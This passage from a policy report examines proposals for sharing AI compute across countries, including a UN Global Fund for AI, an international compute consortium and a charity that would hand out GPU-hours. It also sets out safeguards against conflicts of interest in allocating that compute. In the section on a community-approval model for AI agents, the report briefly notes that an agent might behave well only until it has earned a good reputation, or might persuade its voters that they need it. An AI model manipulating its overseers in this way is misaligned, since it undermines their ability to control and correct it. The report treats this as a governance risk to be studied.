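| Global Fund for AI | Probably the steering committee | Steering committee, with technical panels | Recipient countries and cloud companies | Mostly governments and philanthropies | Not stated |
| Resourced Authority | A regulator or community | A formula, based on people's contributions | The organisation running the agent | Contributors and any sponsor | A slower, more trusted process, for findings of harm |

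### A charity that only hands out compute

Just Compute, a proposed charity, would buy advanced chips, run them in its own data centre, and give machine time to academics and nonprofits. Researchers would apply with projects in areas such as AI safety, ethics and science. The founder would try to raise billions of dollars. Donors could earmark their gifts for particular subjects, though a fixed portion might go to whatever the charity thought most important.

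A charity like this has no member governments that could trade their consent for GPU-hours. It could still end up judging its own work, because it would write the criteria, choose the winners and presumably handle complaints. Donors could also narrow the rules by earmarking their gifts, as some have done with the NAIRR pilot.

One reply to the proposal is that it is unclear why the people who vet applicants should also buy chips and run a data centre, or why a researcher would want time on the charity's machines when she could take money and spend it on any cloud service, or on something she needed more. Another reply is that GPU-hours may be underpriced. If AI systems soon learn to automate valuable research, machine time could become much more valuable, and a charity that owned chips would benefit. But H100 rents rose and then fell within 2026, so the charity could easily buy at the wrong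 time.

The proposer conceded that running a data centre was probably "way too much overhead". Owning chips had been intended partly to slow the leading AI companies by keeping chips away from them. A billion dollars wouldn't slow them much, since it is about a hundredth of the equipment shortfall Martin estimated in August. That aim would also make the charity an awkward partner for any forum that includes those companies.

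Without a data centre, Just Compute would be a grant-maker that pays cloud bills. This would be less ambitious but much easier to start and replace.

### A consortium that only writes standards

The International Compute Governance Consortium would mainly write standards for the responsible use and distribution of compute. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote the proposal for Italy's 2024 G7 presidency. The G7 countries would help found the consortium, but any country could join, and the members would govern it together.

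The consortium would keep a register of large computing clusters in its member states. Owners would report where their machines were, how much capacity they had, and whether they had transferred any of it. They would also check each user's identity and report who used the machines and for what. The consortium would separately study how compute was distributed between regions, industries and populations, and how that distribution affected society and the environment.

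Such a register could help a separate fund decide where to start, for example in a region whose universities had no large cluster. The consortium's members would have no awards to argue over, although they might still argue about what companies had to disclose.

Getting those disclosures would be hard. The proposal cites reporting requirements in a 2023 US executive order as a precedent, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The centre also hopes the consortium will prepare the way for a later organisation that manages access to compute, mainly to keep large amounts from malicious or unsafe developers. If the same governments ran both bodies, a country might hide clusters from the register because it feared the later one would restrict them.

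### What Guterres wants to pay for

The Global Digital Compact asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres to find voluntary ways of paying for AI skills and infrastructure in countries that lack them. A UN advisory body had already recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The body thought no existing fund had the scale and mandate for this, and that the UN's own funds had little AI expertise and did not always pay recipients outside the UN.

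In his July 2025 report, Guterres sorts countries into five tiers. Most tier 0 countries have no AI strategy, little computing power, and unreliable electricity and internet connections. Tier 1 countries have started to experiment, often with basic machines at a university or government institution. Tier 4 countries develop leading models. Private investors expect poor returns in tiers 0 and 1, so Guterres thinks public and charitable money should pay for a minimum of skills, compute, data and models there, along with a national strategy and international cooperation.

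Even if a proposed $60 billion African fund covered all 54 African states, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the other programmes announced so far. Several of those announcements also did not identify a funding source.

### A platform without money and a matching service

The coordination platform "would not directly finance AI initiatives", according to the United Nations report. Governments, foundations and development banks would still decide how to spend their own money. They could agree on common principles and meet every three months to compare plans. If two donors were each planning to pay for a computing centre in Malawi, for example, they could find out before either signed a contract.

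This keeps the convening body out of award decisions, though perhaps not entirely. Guterres suggests that the platform could also select projects for funders to consider, and that a shared hub could assess how well projects were likely to work. If most funders relied on the hub, a country whose project was assessed poorly would struggle to get money from any of them. The report includes no way to challenge an assessment.

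The matching mechanism would handle in-kind contributions such as compute credits and training. It resembles WAICO's planned platform for matching supply and demand. A recipient country would request help that fitted its national AI strategy, and the mechanism would connect it with a company. Guterres describes arrangements in which companies provide services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers.

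Such deals could give a country compute sooner than a fund could. But suppose a company offers 1,000,000 GPU-hours, and Nepal and Zambia each ask for 700,000. The report gives no rule for choosing between them. If the UN lets the company choose, the company may prefer whichever country is likely to buy more later. If UN staff choose, they are allocating compute, even though the UN never owned any.

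### How the Global Fund would work

The Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. It could close once it had met its goals. Countries would submit proposals with aims, activities and budgets, and some payments could depend on results. Independent technical panels would assess the proposals, a steering committee would guide operational decisions, and an administrative agent would manage the money. A separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say.

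The fund would not necessarily run any machines. For countries in the lowest tiers, Guterres suggests a small amount of local computing capacity supplemented by cloud services. The UN counts 92 states as especially vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $33 million. At $3 per GPU-hour, a quarter of that would rent about 100 GPUs running nonstop for three years. That could support a national laboratory and a lot of training, but it wouldn't be enough to develop a leading model.

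Donors and representatives of the recipients would sit on the steering committee, together with UN bodies and other stakeholders. This makes sense because recipients know what their laboratories can use, and donors are unlikely to give a billion dollars without some control over it. But recipients could help judge proposals that compete with their own, and donors could favour countries where their companies want to sell cloud services.

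Much depends on how far the technical panels can restrain the committee. Guterres wants investment decisions to be "subject to" independent assessment, which could mean that a panel can reject a project or that it can only give advice. Suppose a panel ranks Bhutan's proposal above one from a country that a major donor wants to help. If the ranking is binding, the committee can only check that the panel followed the rules, as ICANN's board does with its grants. If the ranking is advice, the committee can fund the other country's proposal instead.

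Equal representation could also limit the donors' influence. The Global Agriculture and Food Security Program's steering committee has at most 16 voting members, half representing contributors and half representing regions (GAFSP, 2024). The World Bank acts as trustee. Under simple majority voting, neither half of such a committee could approve an award alone. But a representative could still vote on her own country's proposal, so the fund would also need a recusal rule.

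### What an administrative agent does

The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, which is separate from the proposed Global Fund for AI, is a small existing model for these arrangements. The Digital Cooperation Fund (2025) supports work on six themes, including AI governance and open-source software, but none is specifically about providing compute. Its administrative agent, a UN office that specialises in trust funds, signs agreements with donors, receives and invests their money, and transfers it to recipients after the steering committee decides. The agent charges 1% of contributions, which would be $30 million on a $3 billion fund.

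An agent of this kind has even less discretion than PTI, the ICANN affiliate, because it doesn't provide the service itself. Its independence would make it harder for a donor to interfere with payments but wouldn't make the awards fairer.

In the Digital Cooperation Fund, the UN's digital technology office chairs the steering committee, and UNDP and UN University have the other voting seats. The committee tries to reach consensus, but the chair decides if it can't. That prevents deadlock but gives one office the final word. The same office houses the secretariat, which organises calls for proposals and serves as the technical committee that reviews them. UNDP and UN University can receive money to run projects. This arrangement may be adequate for a small fund that mainly supports cooperation between UN agencies, but it would be a poor model for dividing billions of dollars among governments.

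### Who would pay, and who would investigate?

Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money for the Global Fund for AI. Guterres also suggests that large technology companies could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require donations on $6 trillion of transactions. He compares the idea to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health organisation Unitaid since 2006. Governments made that charge compulsory, whereas technology companies could stop donating at any time.

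Development banks could add loans, and creditors could cancel a country's debts if it spent an equivalent amount on AI. Selling bonds backed by donors' promises to pay over many years would raise a lot of money early. This suits data centres with high construction costs, but it suits chips less well because donors could still be paying for them long after they became obsolete.

Guterres models the fund's governance on the health-focused Global Fund. He adopts its national committees, mixed board, technical review panel and payments for results. He also describes its independent inspector general, but does not list that office among the features to copy. This omission is serious because the inspector general found many national committees breaking their conflict-of-interest rules.

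The proposal asks for independent evaluation, an annual public report, and publication of the fund's contributions and decisions. An evaluator can find out whether training courses improved people's skills, but investigating a minister who steered a contract to a relative is a different task. The proposal has no appeals body either. Its financial reports would show only the fund's overall spending, so outsiders might see which country won an award but not how it used the money.

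Tech Policy Press argued that the platform, the matching mechanism and the fund need safeguards against conflicts of interest. It also noted that the UN's digital technology office has few secure posts and depends heavily on voluntary funding. If that office managed the new fund, it might have to enforce the rules against donors who also paid its staff.

### The fund in late 2026

More than a year after the report, the Global Fund for AI still appears to be a proposal. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* progress page lists only one milestone for AI financing, the submission of the report.

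Guterres renewed his appeal for a $3 billion AI fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026). He said the target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Guterres, *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*). He also announced that member states were forming a network to exchange knowledge about AI capacity-building.

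In May, CCG and GNI (2026) asked the UN to advance the fund and find ways to finance it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was still calling for the fund's "establishment" at the Global Dialogue in July (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026). The Dialogue's co-chairs later noted calls for more investment in computing power, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports no decision to set up the fund.

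The politics became harder in September. At the General Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Neither was talking specifically about the fund, and other countries could pay for it without the United States. But many of the technology companies Guterres hopes will contribute are American.

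Governments may also prefer their own programmes. South Korea's president told the Assembly that his country would set up a global AI hub with international organisations, development banks, companies and universities. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres is stepping down after ten years in office. He is the fund's best-known advocate, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

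### Pooling machines across borders

Countries could also buy a cluster together and settle their rights to it by contract. Avinash Kothuri and Haakon Huynh plan to design a legal framework for this, according to their funding page on Manifund, a website where people seek money for charitable projects. Several countries in a region would finance computing infrastructure and share it under transparent rules. The project's $23,000 budget would cover two expert meetings and a policy brief. Kothuri and Huynh describe the problem on the funding page and plan to propose answers in the brief.

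A useful framework would need rules for when a member leaves. Suppose three countries pay 60%, 30% and 10% of the cost of 1,000 chips and divide the machine time in the same proportions, as EuroHPC's members do with their reserved share of LUMI. They would get about 5.3 million, 2.6 million and 0.9 million GPU-hours a year. If the largest contributor left after a year, the other two would have to cover its 60% of the running costs or shut down part of the cluster.

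A contract could set a notice period and an exit fee. It could also name an outside arbitrator for disputes between members, which none of the UN proposals does. But the members would still be both owners and users, so a contract would separate these two roles less than a fund with binding technical panels.

### Four institutions for eight jobs

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, start with the jobs that international AI bodies might need to do. They list eight, such as building consensus, setting safety standards, and giving countries access to AI. They then group the jobs into four institutions, putting together those that seem to help one another and that existing organisations already combine:

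- **Commission on Frontier AI.** Experts would try to agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate science.
- **Advanced AI Governance Organization.** It would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly check compliance. One precedent is the IAEA.
- **Frontier AI Collaborative.** This partnership of governments and companies would develop advanced AI or distribute access to it. Its precedents include Gavi and the IAEA's fuel bank.
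- **AI Safety Project.** Leading researchers would get compute and access to advanced models for safety research, in an arrangement similar to the physics laboratory CERN.

This plan separates consensus-building from distribution. The Collaborative might still both build AI systems and decide who can use them, though these jobs could be separate too. The argument for combining them is that commercial developers may neglect poorer countries' needs, so people who know those needs should help build the technology. The drawback is that an organisation with its own AI model has a reason to keep offering it, even if another model would serve users better.

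Providing access to a finished model also takes much less compute than training one. The Collaborative could therefore serve many users with the machine time one large research project needs. It would still have to ration access if demand exceeded its capacity, and users would have less freedom to build something of their own.

Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that the Collaborative could use access to draw countries into AI governance. That would connect it to the Governance Organization again. If the Governance Organization found that a country had broken a safety standard, the Collaborative might have to cut off that country's access. Governments would then have a reason to fight over how the Governance Organization wrote and applied the standard.

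They leave open whether a different grouping would work better. They also expect the Collaborative to have trouble distributing technology that people could use to cause harm, and expect many recipients to lack the education and infrastructure to benefit from it. The AI Safety Project might draw researchers away from AI companies where they could do more good.

### Compute that depends on continuing approval

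Chandra and colleagues go furthest in combining convening and allocation. Their model covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as managing a city's electricity grid. The people an agent affects would decide together whether it may run and how much compute it gets. They would decide again every period, so approval would never be permanent.

Each period has five steps:

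1. Outside safety evaluators set a maximum amount of compute, which no amount of public support can raise. The organisation running the agent puts up a bond.
2. Verified people contribute a special governance currency, either to authorise the agent or to halt it.
3. A formula turns the contributions into a score for each side.
4. If the supporters' score is high enough, and far enough ahead of the objectors', the agent receives a licence for a limited amount of compute. Otherwise, contributors get their currency back.
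5. After the agent has run, independent checks establish what it did. If it caused harm, the bond goes to the objectors it harmed.

To calculate a side's score, the formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If five supporters contribute 4 units each, their score is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100. A single objector who contributes 36 units scores 36. The objector contributed more than the supporters' combined 20 units, but the supporters win because there are more of them.

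The agent needs a bigger lead to start than to continue, so it doesn't keep switching on and off when opinion is closely divided. Suppose it needs a lead of 50 points to start and 20 to continue, and each point gives it 1,000 GPU-hours, up to a safety limit of 50,000. The five supporters stay, and a new objector joins with 4 units in each of the next two periods.

| Period | Supporters' score | Objectors' score | Lead | Compute released |
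|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 36 | 64 | 50,000 GPU-hours, the safety limit |
| 2 | 100 | 64 | 36 | 36,000 GPU-hours |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | None |

No single participant has an automatic veto, but opponents can reduce the agent's compute before they have enough support to stop it. A forum that works by consensus usually can't respond gradually. The model also makes the decision easy to enforce. The proposal calls for chips that run only with a valid licence. This technology is still at the prototype stage, but a shared computing centre could stop the agent's jobs without it.

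The formula can also produce a bad decision. The objector in the first period may have contributed 36 units because she is rich, in which case limiting her influence makes sense, or because she has the most to lose. If the contributions reflect what the agent is worth to each person, she loses more than the five supporters gain. The bond might compensate her afterwards, but only if someone can prove the harm.

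### Where the approval model breaks down

Chandra and colleagues say the central open problem is that the agent could influence the people who vote on its compute. It might behave well only until it had earned a good reputation, or persuade people that they needed it. The proposed remedies are only partial, such as basing payments for harm on verified events instead of public opinion.

Verification is difficult too. A chip may be able to record which model ran and for how long, but not whether the results hurt anyone. Determining harm takes an audit or something like a court, with a way to challenge the findings. The proposal therefore covers only cases with clear outcomes, such as whether the power stayed on, and excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

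The model also assumes that someone has checked that every contributor is a different person. If the objector with 36 units could pose as nine people contributing 4 each, her score would rise from 36 to 324. She could get the same result by splitting the currency with eight friends. Low turnout would also weaken the model, and the formula only partly corrects for differences in wealth. The proof that broad support wins also assumes that participants know how much the agent is worth to one another, which is unlikely in a large community.

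An organisation has little reason to accept this kind of control voluntarily. The authors propose limiting its legal liability if it stays within the approved conditions, but that gives it a reason to accept only if the law would otherwise hold it responsible. They think the model could also work where users already govern a service together, and they consider shared scientific computing a strong fit.

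Even there, the model sets how much compute one agent may use. The authors leave the question of how to divide a common pool among several agents to future work. A group with 1,000,000 GPU-hours and 30 applicants would therefore still need another way to choose among the applicants.

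## Which conflicts remain after the functions are separated, and which safeguards reduce them?

Suppose a governance group has 20 member organisations and a pool of 1,000,000 GPU-hours. It receives 60 applications for 40,000 hours each, so it can fund 25. Twelve of the applications come from members, each from a different organisation. If members' applications are about as good as the others, members should win about five awards. The figures and later details of this example are invented.

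### The same 60 applications under three arrangements

If the whole group decides by consensus, 12 of the 20 deciders are also applicants. Each could leave the room while the others discuss that member's application. But 11 of the 19 who stay are also applicants, and they can judge one another's applications leniently. At worst, members approve all 12 of their own projects and leave 13 awards for 48 outsiders, whose chance of success falls from 42% to 27%. One member can also hold up the whole list by objecting. Rejected outsiders can complain only to the people who rejected them.

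The group could instead appoint an internal panel of experts to rank the applications and then approve the panel's list. Members would no longer score applications, but they would choose the panellists, decide whether to reappoint them, and be able to send the list back. A panellist who works for a member has an obvious conflict of interest, and other panellists may still want to please members in order to be reappointed.

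Under full separation, the group writes the criteria and an outside entity makes the awards without the group's approval, so no member can block an award. But the entity will want the group to renew its contract, and 12 of the 20 members who decide on renewal are applicants.

| Step | Who has an interest | What can block an award | Who can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria, in all three cases | The 12 members that apply | A criterion that excludes the applicant | The group |
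| Choosing winners: whole group | The same 12 members | One sustained objection, or too few members left after recusals | The group |
| Choosing winners: internal panel | Panellists with ties to applicants, and the members who appoint them | A low score, or the group's refusal to approve the list | The panel or the group |
| Choosing winners: separate entity | The entity, which wants its contract renewed | A low score or a finding that the application breaks the rules | An outside examiner, if the contract provides for one |
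| Delivering the hours, in all three cases | Suppliers and their governments | A donor's conditions, a lack of machines or an export control | The supplier, or the government that issues licences |

Separation changes who chooses the winners. It leaves the group in charge of the criteria and suppliers in charge of the machines.

### Favouring applicants through the criteria

Suppose the group requires applicants to have three years' experience with large clusters. Ten of the 12 members qualify, but only 20 of the 48 outsiders do. A fair entity would then give members about eight of the 25 awards instead of five.

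Existing programmes have criteria with similar effects. INCITE (2024), which awards time on some of the largest US government supercomputers, is for computationally intensive, large-scale projects, so it is little help to a newcomer with a small one. According to an ADR Association presentation (2025), companies that win a particular European Innovation Council award get priority and can skip further evaluation when they request time on EuroHPC's AI machines. Both rules have sensible purposes, since a very large machine should run jobs that need it and there is little point in evaluating the same company twice.

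But early success can also build on itself. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen et al., 2025) describes a study of researchers close to the cutoff in a funding competition. Those just above it later received more than twice as much funding as those just below, partly because the losers stopped competing. A rule that favors past winners could widen such gaps between laboratories that started out almost equal.

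### When the operating entity drifts

The relationship between the group and its entity creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. The principal (the group) hires an agent (the entity) to do work that the principal can't easily do or check itself. The agent knows more about the work than the principal and has aims of its own, such as a manageable workload or a renewed contract. Its decisions can therefore drift from its instructions without openly breaking any of them.

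For example, the group may ask the entity to support newcomers but judge it by how busy it keeps the machines. The entity will then prefer laboratories whose code already runs well. For some of the chips it donates to the NAIRR pilot, Microsoft similarly favours projects that can start at once and use the GPUs fully. That avoids waste, but a laboratory training its first model will rarely be able to do both.

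The group could reduce drift by also measuring how many hours go to first-time users. It could write more detailed instructions, but members would then decide more of the outcome, which separation was meant to prevent. A longer contract gives the entity less reason to please members but makes it harder to replace if it performs badly. A fixed term of several years, with dismissal only for published reasons, seems a reasonable compromise.

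### Conditions on donated compute

When the NAIRR pilot began in 2024, some companies tied their gifts to particular uses, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society. Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* tells applicants that individual resources may have their own eligibility rules, which affect where the pilot can place approved projects.

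Conditions can also cover how researchers work. According to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025), Microsoft's 2025 offer of credits for large NAIRR projects set a deadline of 15 June 2026 for using them and required recipients to be ready to publish their results and take part in interviews. UCF, a Florida university, describes drug discovery, materials and chip design as topics that Microsoft preferred but did not require. If that is right, the crop-disease laboratory could have applied after all, though probably with worse odds.

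Public programmes attach conditions too. According to EuroHPC JU, users of its AI Factories generally have to acknowledge the machines in their publications, help with publicity events and submit a final report. These duties take up some of researchers' time but have little influence on who is awarded compute.

Restrictions on topics can have much larger effects. Suppose a company donates 400,000 of the group's 1,000,000 hours for health research only, and eight of the 60 applications are about health. Each of the eight can receive 40,000 hours, which leaves 80,000 unused. The other 52 applications compete for 15 awards, so their chance of success is 29%. The group makes 23 awards instead of 25, and its reviewers have had no say in the main decision. The group could avoid losing those two awards by accepting restricted gifts only if the donor lets unused hours return to the general pool.

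### Export controls

A government can stop an award that everyone else has approved. On 19 November 2026, the United States began to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to export such chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for significant compute is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. According to BIS (2026), the US export control agency, the rule is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips.

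If the winners had to use the whole pool of 1,000,000 hours within 30 days, they would need about 1,400 chips, while using a single award of 40,000 hours would take 56. But the threshold covers everything a data centre provides to companies in the restricted group, so even a small award could push a centre over it if the centre were already close, which only the operator would know.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is headquartered in the US. A programme that wanted to build its own cluster in Brazil with these chips would therefore need American permission.

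Research centres also restrict who can use their computers. OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024), which applies to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, denies access to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Iran has signed WAICO's founding agreement, so WAICO couldn't promise all its members time on Oak Ridge's machines. Project leaders must also report changes in their plans so that the laboratory can check for new export problems. Users of ACCESS, through which NSF shares research computers, must not be associated with organisations on any of several US government lists (ACCESS (2025)).

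No appeals body within a compute programme can overturn these restrictions. The operator can check for them before reviewers rank the applications, so that an award doesn't fall through after a month's work. Buying from suppliers in several countries would also help, although the American rule applies to covered chips wherever they are.

### Recusal and bans

Recusal is hardest to apply where most decision-makers have a stake, as they did at California's stem cell agency. The law that created the agency reserved almost all board seats for officials of institutions or companies that could receive its grants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is California’s stem cell program preparing to waste $700,000?*. The California Stem Cell Report, a blog that has followed the agency since 2005, says members couldn't vote on grants to their own institutions but did approve the plans for every funding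 round.

By early 2013, about 90% of the $1.8 billion awarded had gone to institutions linked to past or present board members, according to the California Stem Cell Report. California's leading universities would have won a lot of money from any competent panel, so the figure doesn't prove favouritism, but these links made it hard to rule out. A court had found the board's structure legal, yet the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, thought the structure would keep drawing scrutiny and using up the agency's resources.

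The Institute of Medicine, which reviewed the agency in 2012, recommended more board members without a stake and no guaranteed seats for any organisation. It acknowledged that the original arrangement had protected the agency from political interference in its early years (Lab Manager's *Review Recommends Changes at Stem Cell Institute*). The agency's chairman proposed a smaller change in which 13 of the 29 board members would stop voting on grants.

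In a later count, the linked institutions' share was 79%, or $2.1 billion. If both counts used the same definition, these institutions received a little over half of the money awarded between the two counts. Wider recusal may have contributed to the drop, but the agency may also have started to fund different kinds of work.

According to the proposal, barring members from voting on their own applications isn't enough when all applicants compete for the same pool of compute. In the example, a member who votes against a strong outsider improves her own chances, so all 12 members who applied would have to stay out of every award decision, leaving eight to decide.

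Someone also has to identify the conflicts. The ALMA radio telescope in Chile asks applicants for observing time to review one another's proposals. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) examines a round in which the observatory made 14,970 review assignments. Before sending them out, it used automated checks to remove those in which the reviewer and the lead applicant worked at the same institution or seemed to be close collaborators. Reviewers could then declare other conflicts, but in 59 cases staff didn't accept the declaration and asked the reviewer to continue. ALMA's checks would be a good model for a compute programme with enough data on its applicants.

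Software can't detect a friendship that leaves no written record. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) describes evidence that paying people for accurate judgements can discourage them from favouring family and friends. Paying for accuracy is harder to arrange for research, because nobody knows the right answer when reviewers give their scores.

Banning interested parties from a decision is simpler than having them recuse themselves case by case. EuroHPC JU bars member states from evaluating or choosing the consortia that will build its AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. Its governing board chooses the consortia with advice from independent experts. Member states sit on that board, so the ban depends on their representatives staying out of the decision.

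The group could also ban its members from applying. That would leave 48 applications for 25 awards and remove the members' direct interest. But it would exclude perhaps five projects that deserved to win, and members could still apply through partner laboratories. Organisations that joined because they lacked compute would probably leave.

### Published formulas

A formula leaves little room for favours if the group publishes it before anyone applies. The simplest formula, equal shares, would give each of the 60 applicants 16,667 hours, but each project needs 40,000.

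Cutting every request by the same percentage would encourage laboratories to exaggerate their needs. If one laboratory asked for 96,000 hours and the others still asked for 40,000 each, it would get about 39,000 and the others about 16,300 each. A fixed allowance, like the African registry's cap on addresses, avoids this problem but suits only small projects.

Whichever formula the members choose, they should fix it for several rounds before the first call for applications.

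### How far expert reviewers agree

Independent reviewers have no application of their own to protect, but they still often disagree about the quality of the applications they review. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications and found no agreement on quality in either the scores or the written comments. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

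Discussion brought grant reviewers on the same panel close to consensus, but different panels reached different conclusions. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

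Larger and more recent data are less discouraging. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, so differences between applications explained at least half of the variation in scores, though researchers usually want a reliability of 0.75. Part of the contrast with the NIH results may be statistical, because reliability looks lower when applications are similar in quality.

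Only 3% of the disagreement among reviewers in Norway arose because some consistently disagreed with their colleagues more than others did, so removing those reviewers wouldn't help much. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expect modest gains from clearer criteria and more structured forms.

Adding reviewers also makes the scores more reliable. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Single-reviewer reliability at one of the Norwegian funders was 0.29, which gives 0.45 for two reviewers and 0.77 for eight. Eight reviews for each of 60 applications would take about 900 hours, at just under two hours per review, the time that reviewers reported in a German programme. The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, but eight reviewers who all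 prefer famous universities will agree closely and still be biased.

Honest disagreement also makes favouritism harder to spot. If reviewers often differ by two points on a seven-point scale, nobody will notice a reviewer who adds two points for a friend.

### Drawing lots among qualified applicants

Reviewers are better at recognising weak applications than at ranking good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an analysis of NIH grants in which review scores had some predictive value for the top 2% but almost none between the top 2% and the top 20%, where funders usually set the cutoff.

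Several funders therefore have reviewers reject weak applications, then draw lots among the rest. The British Academy has done this since 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners at random from the roughly 60% that pass. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications per round rose from about 600 to more than 1,100. In the 2025–26 round, 19% of applicants won a grant (British Academy).

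Researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17% of awards, but also from 13% to 19% of applications, so most of the gain came from more of them applying. There was no comparison group, and something other than the lottery may have encouraged them to apply. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the academy's chief executive also said that rejected applicants accepted the results more readily, which would help a forum that has to keep working with applicants it has turned down.

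A lottery also limits how much a biased reviewer can help a friend. If 60% of the applications in the example pass the threshold, 36 enter the draw for 25 awards. About seven of those would come from members, who would win about five awards. If biased reviewers let all 12 members through, the draw would have 41 entries and members would win about seven awards. If the same reviewers picked the winners directly, members could win 12.

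*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a threshold lottery may fund one proposal while rejecting a clearly better one. The group could reduce this risk by directly funding the few applications that nearly every reviewer ranks at the top and drawing lots for the remaining awards. That would give biased reviewers back some of their influence, so the number of direct awards should be small.

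A German foundation that funds innovation in higher education held a lottery before peer review in its 2024 round, which Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. From 5,792 eligible short outlines, the foundation drew 500, received 461 full proposals and funded 152. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who was willing had written a full proposal. Both figures rely on people's own estimates of their hours.

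Women's share of the awards rose from 38% in 2022 to 47% in 2024. In 2022 the foundation had taken applications first come, first served and then reviewed them, so the rise doesn't show that a lottery is better for women than ordinary peer review. Applicants split almost evenly on which system they preferred overall, but only 35% thought the lottery was fairer. A programme with 60 applications could read them all. Drawing lots first would save a lot of work if there were 6,000, but it would discard most of the best projects unread.

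It is still unclear whether lotteries lead to better research. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* outlines a trial for a British health programme that would compare a lottery among fundable proposals with a committee's choices and measure the benefit to patients. A compute programme could run a similar trial by awarding half of its compute hours by panel and half by lottery.

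### Audits and appeals

An audit can reveal patterns that no single decision shows. Suppose 36 applications pass the threshold, including 11 of the 12 from members but only 25 of the 48 from outsiders. If membership made no difference, at least 11 of the members' applications would pass in only about one round in 90. Members may have written better applications, but an auditor should read the reviews to check. She would need the scores, the declared conflicts and a record of who left the room. The Global Fund's auditors found that many national committees had no such records. She should also report to someone other than the entity's managers, preferably in public.

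Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but they can also reopen the whole competition. At California's stem cell agency, applicants rejected by reviewers could petition the board in public, and 32% of these petitions succeeded, according to the California Stem Cell Report. That rate could mean that the reviewers made many mistakes or that the board found it hard to refuse people in person. The Institute of Medicine recommended ending these petitions.

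If 20 of the 35 losing applicants in the example appealed and six won, the group would owe them 240,000 hours that it had already given away. It could instead make 23 awards and reserve 80,000 hours for appeals. An examiner from outside the group and the entity would have ten days to decide complaints about bias or broken procedures. If she found that a reviewer had unfairly kept an application below the threshold, the applicant would have missed a draw that offered about a 64% chance of an award. The examiner could then hold a new draw for that applicant with the same odds. If nobody won an appeal, the reserved hours would go to the next two applications from the original draw.
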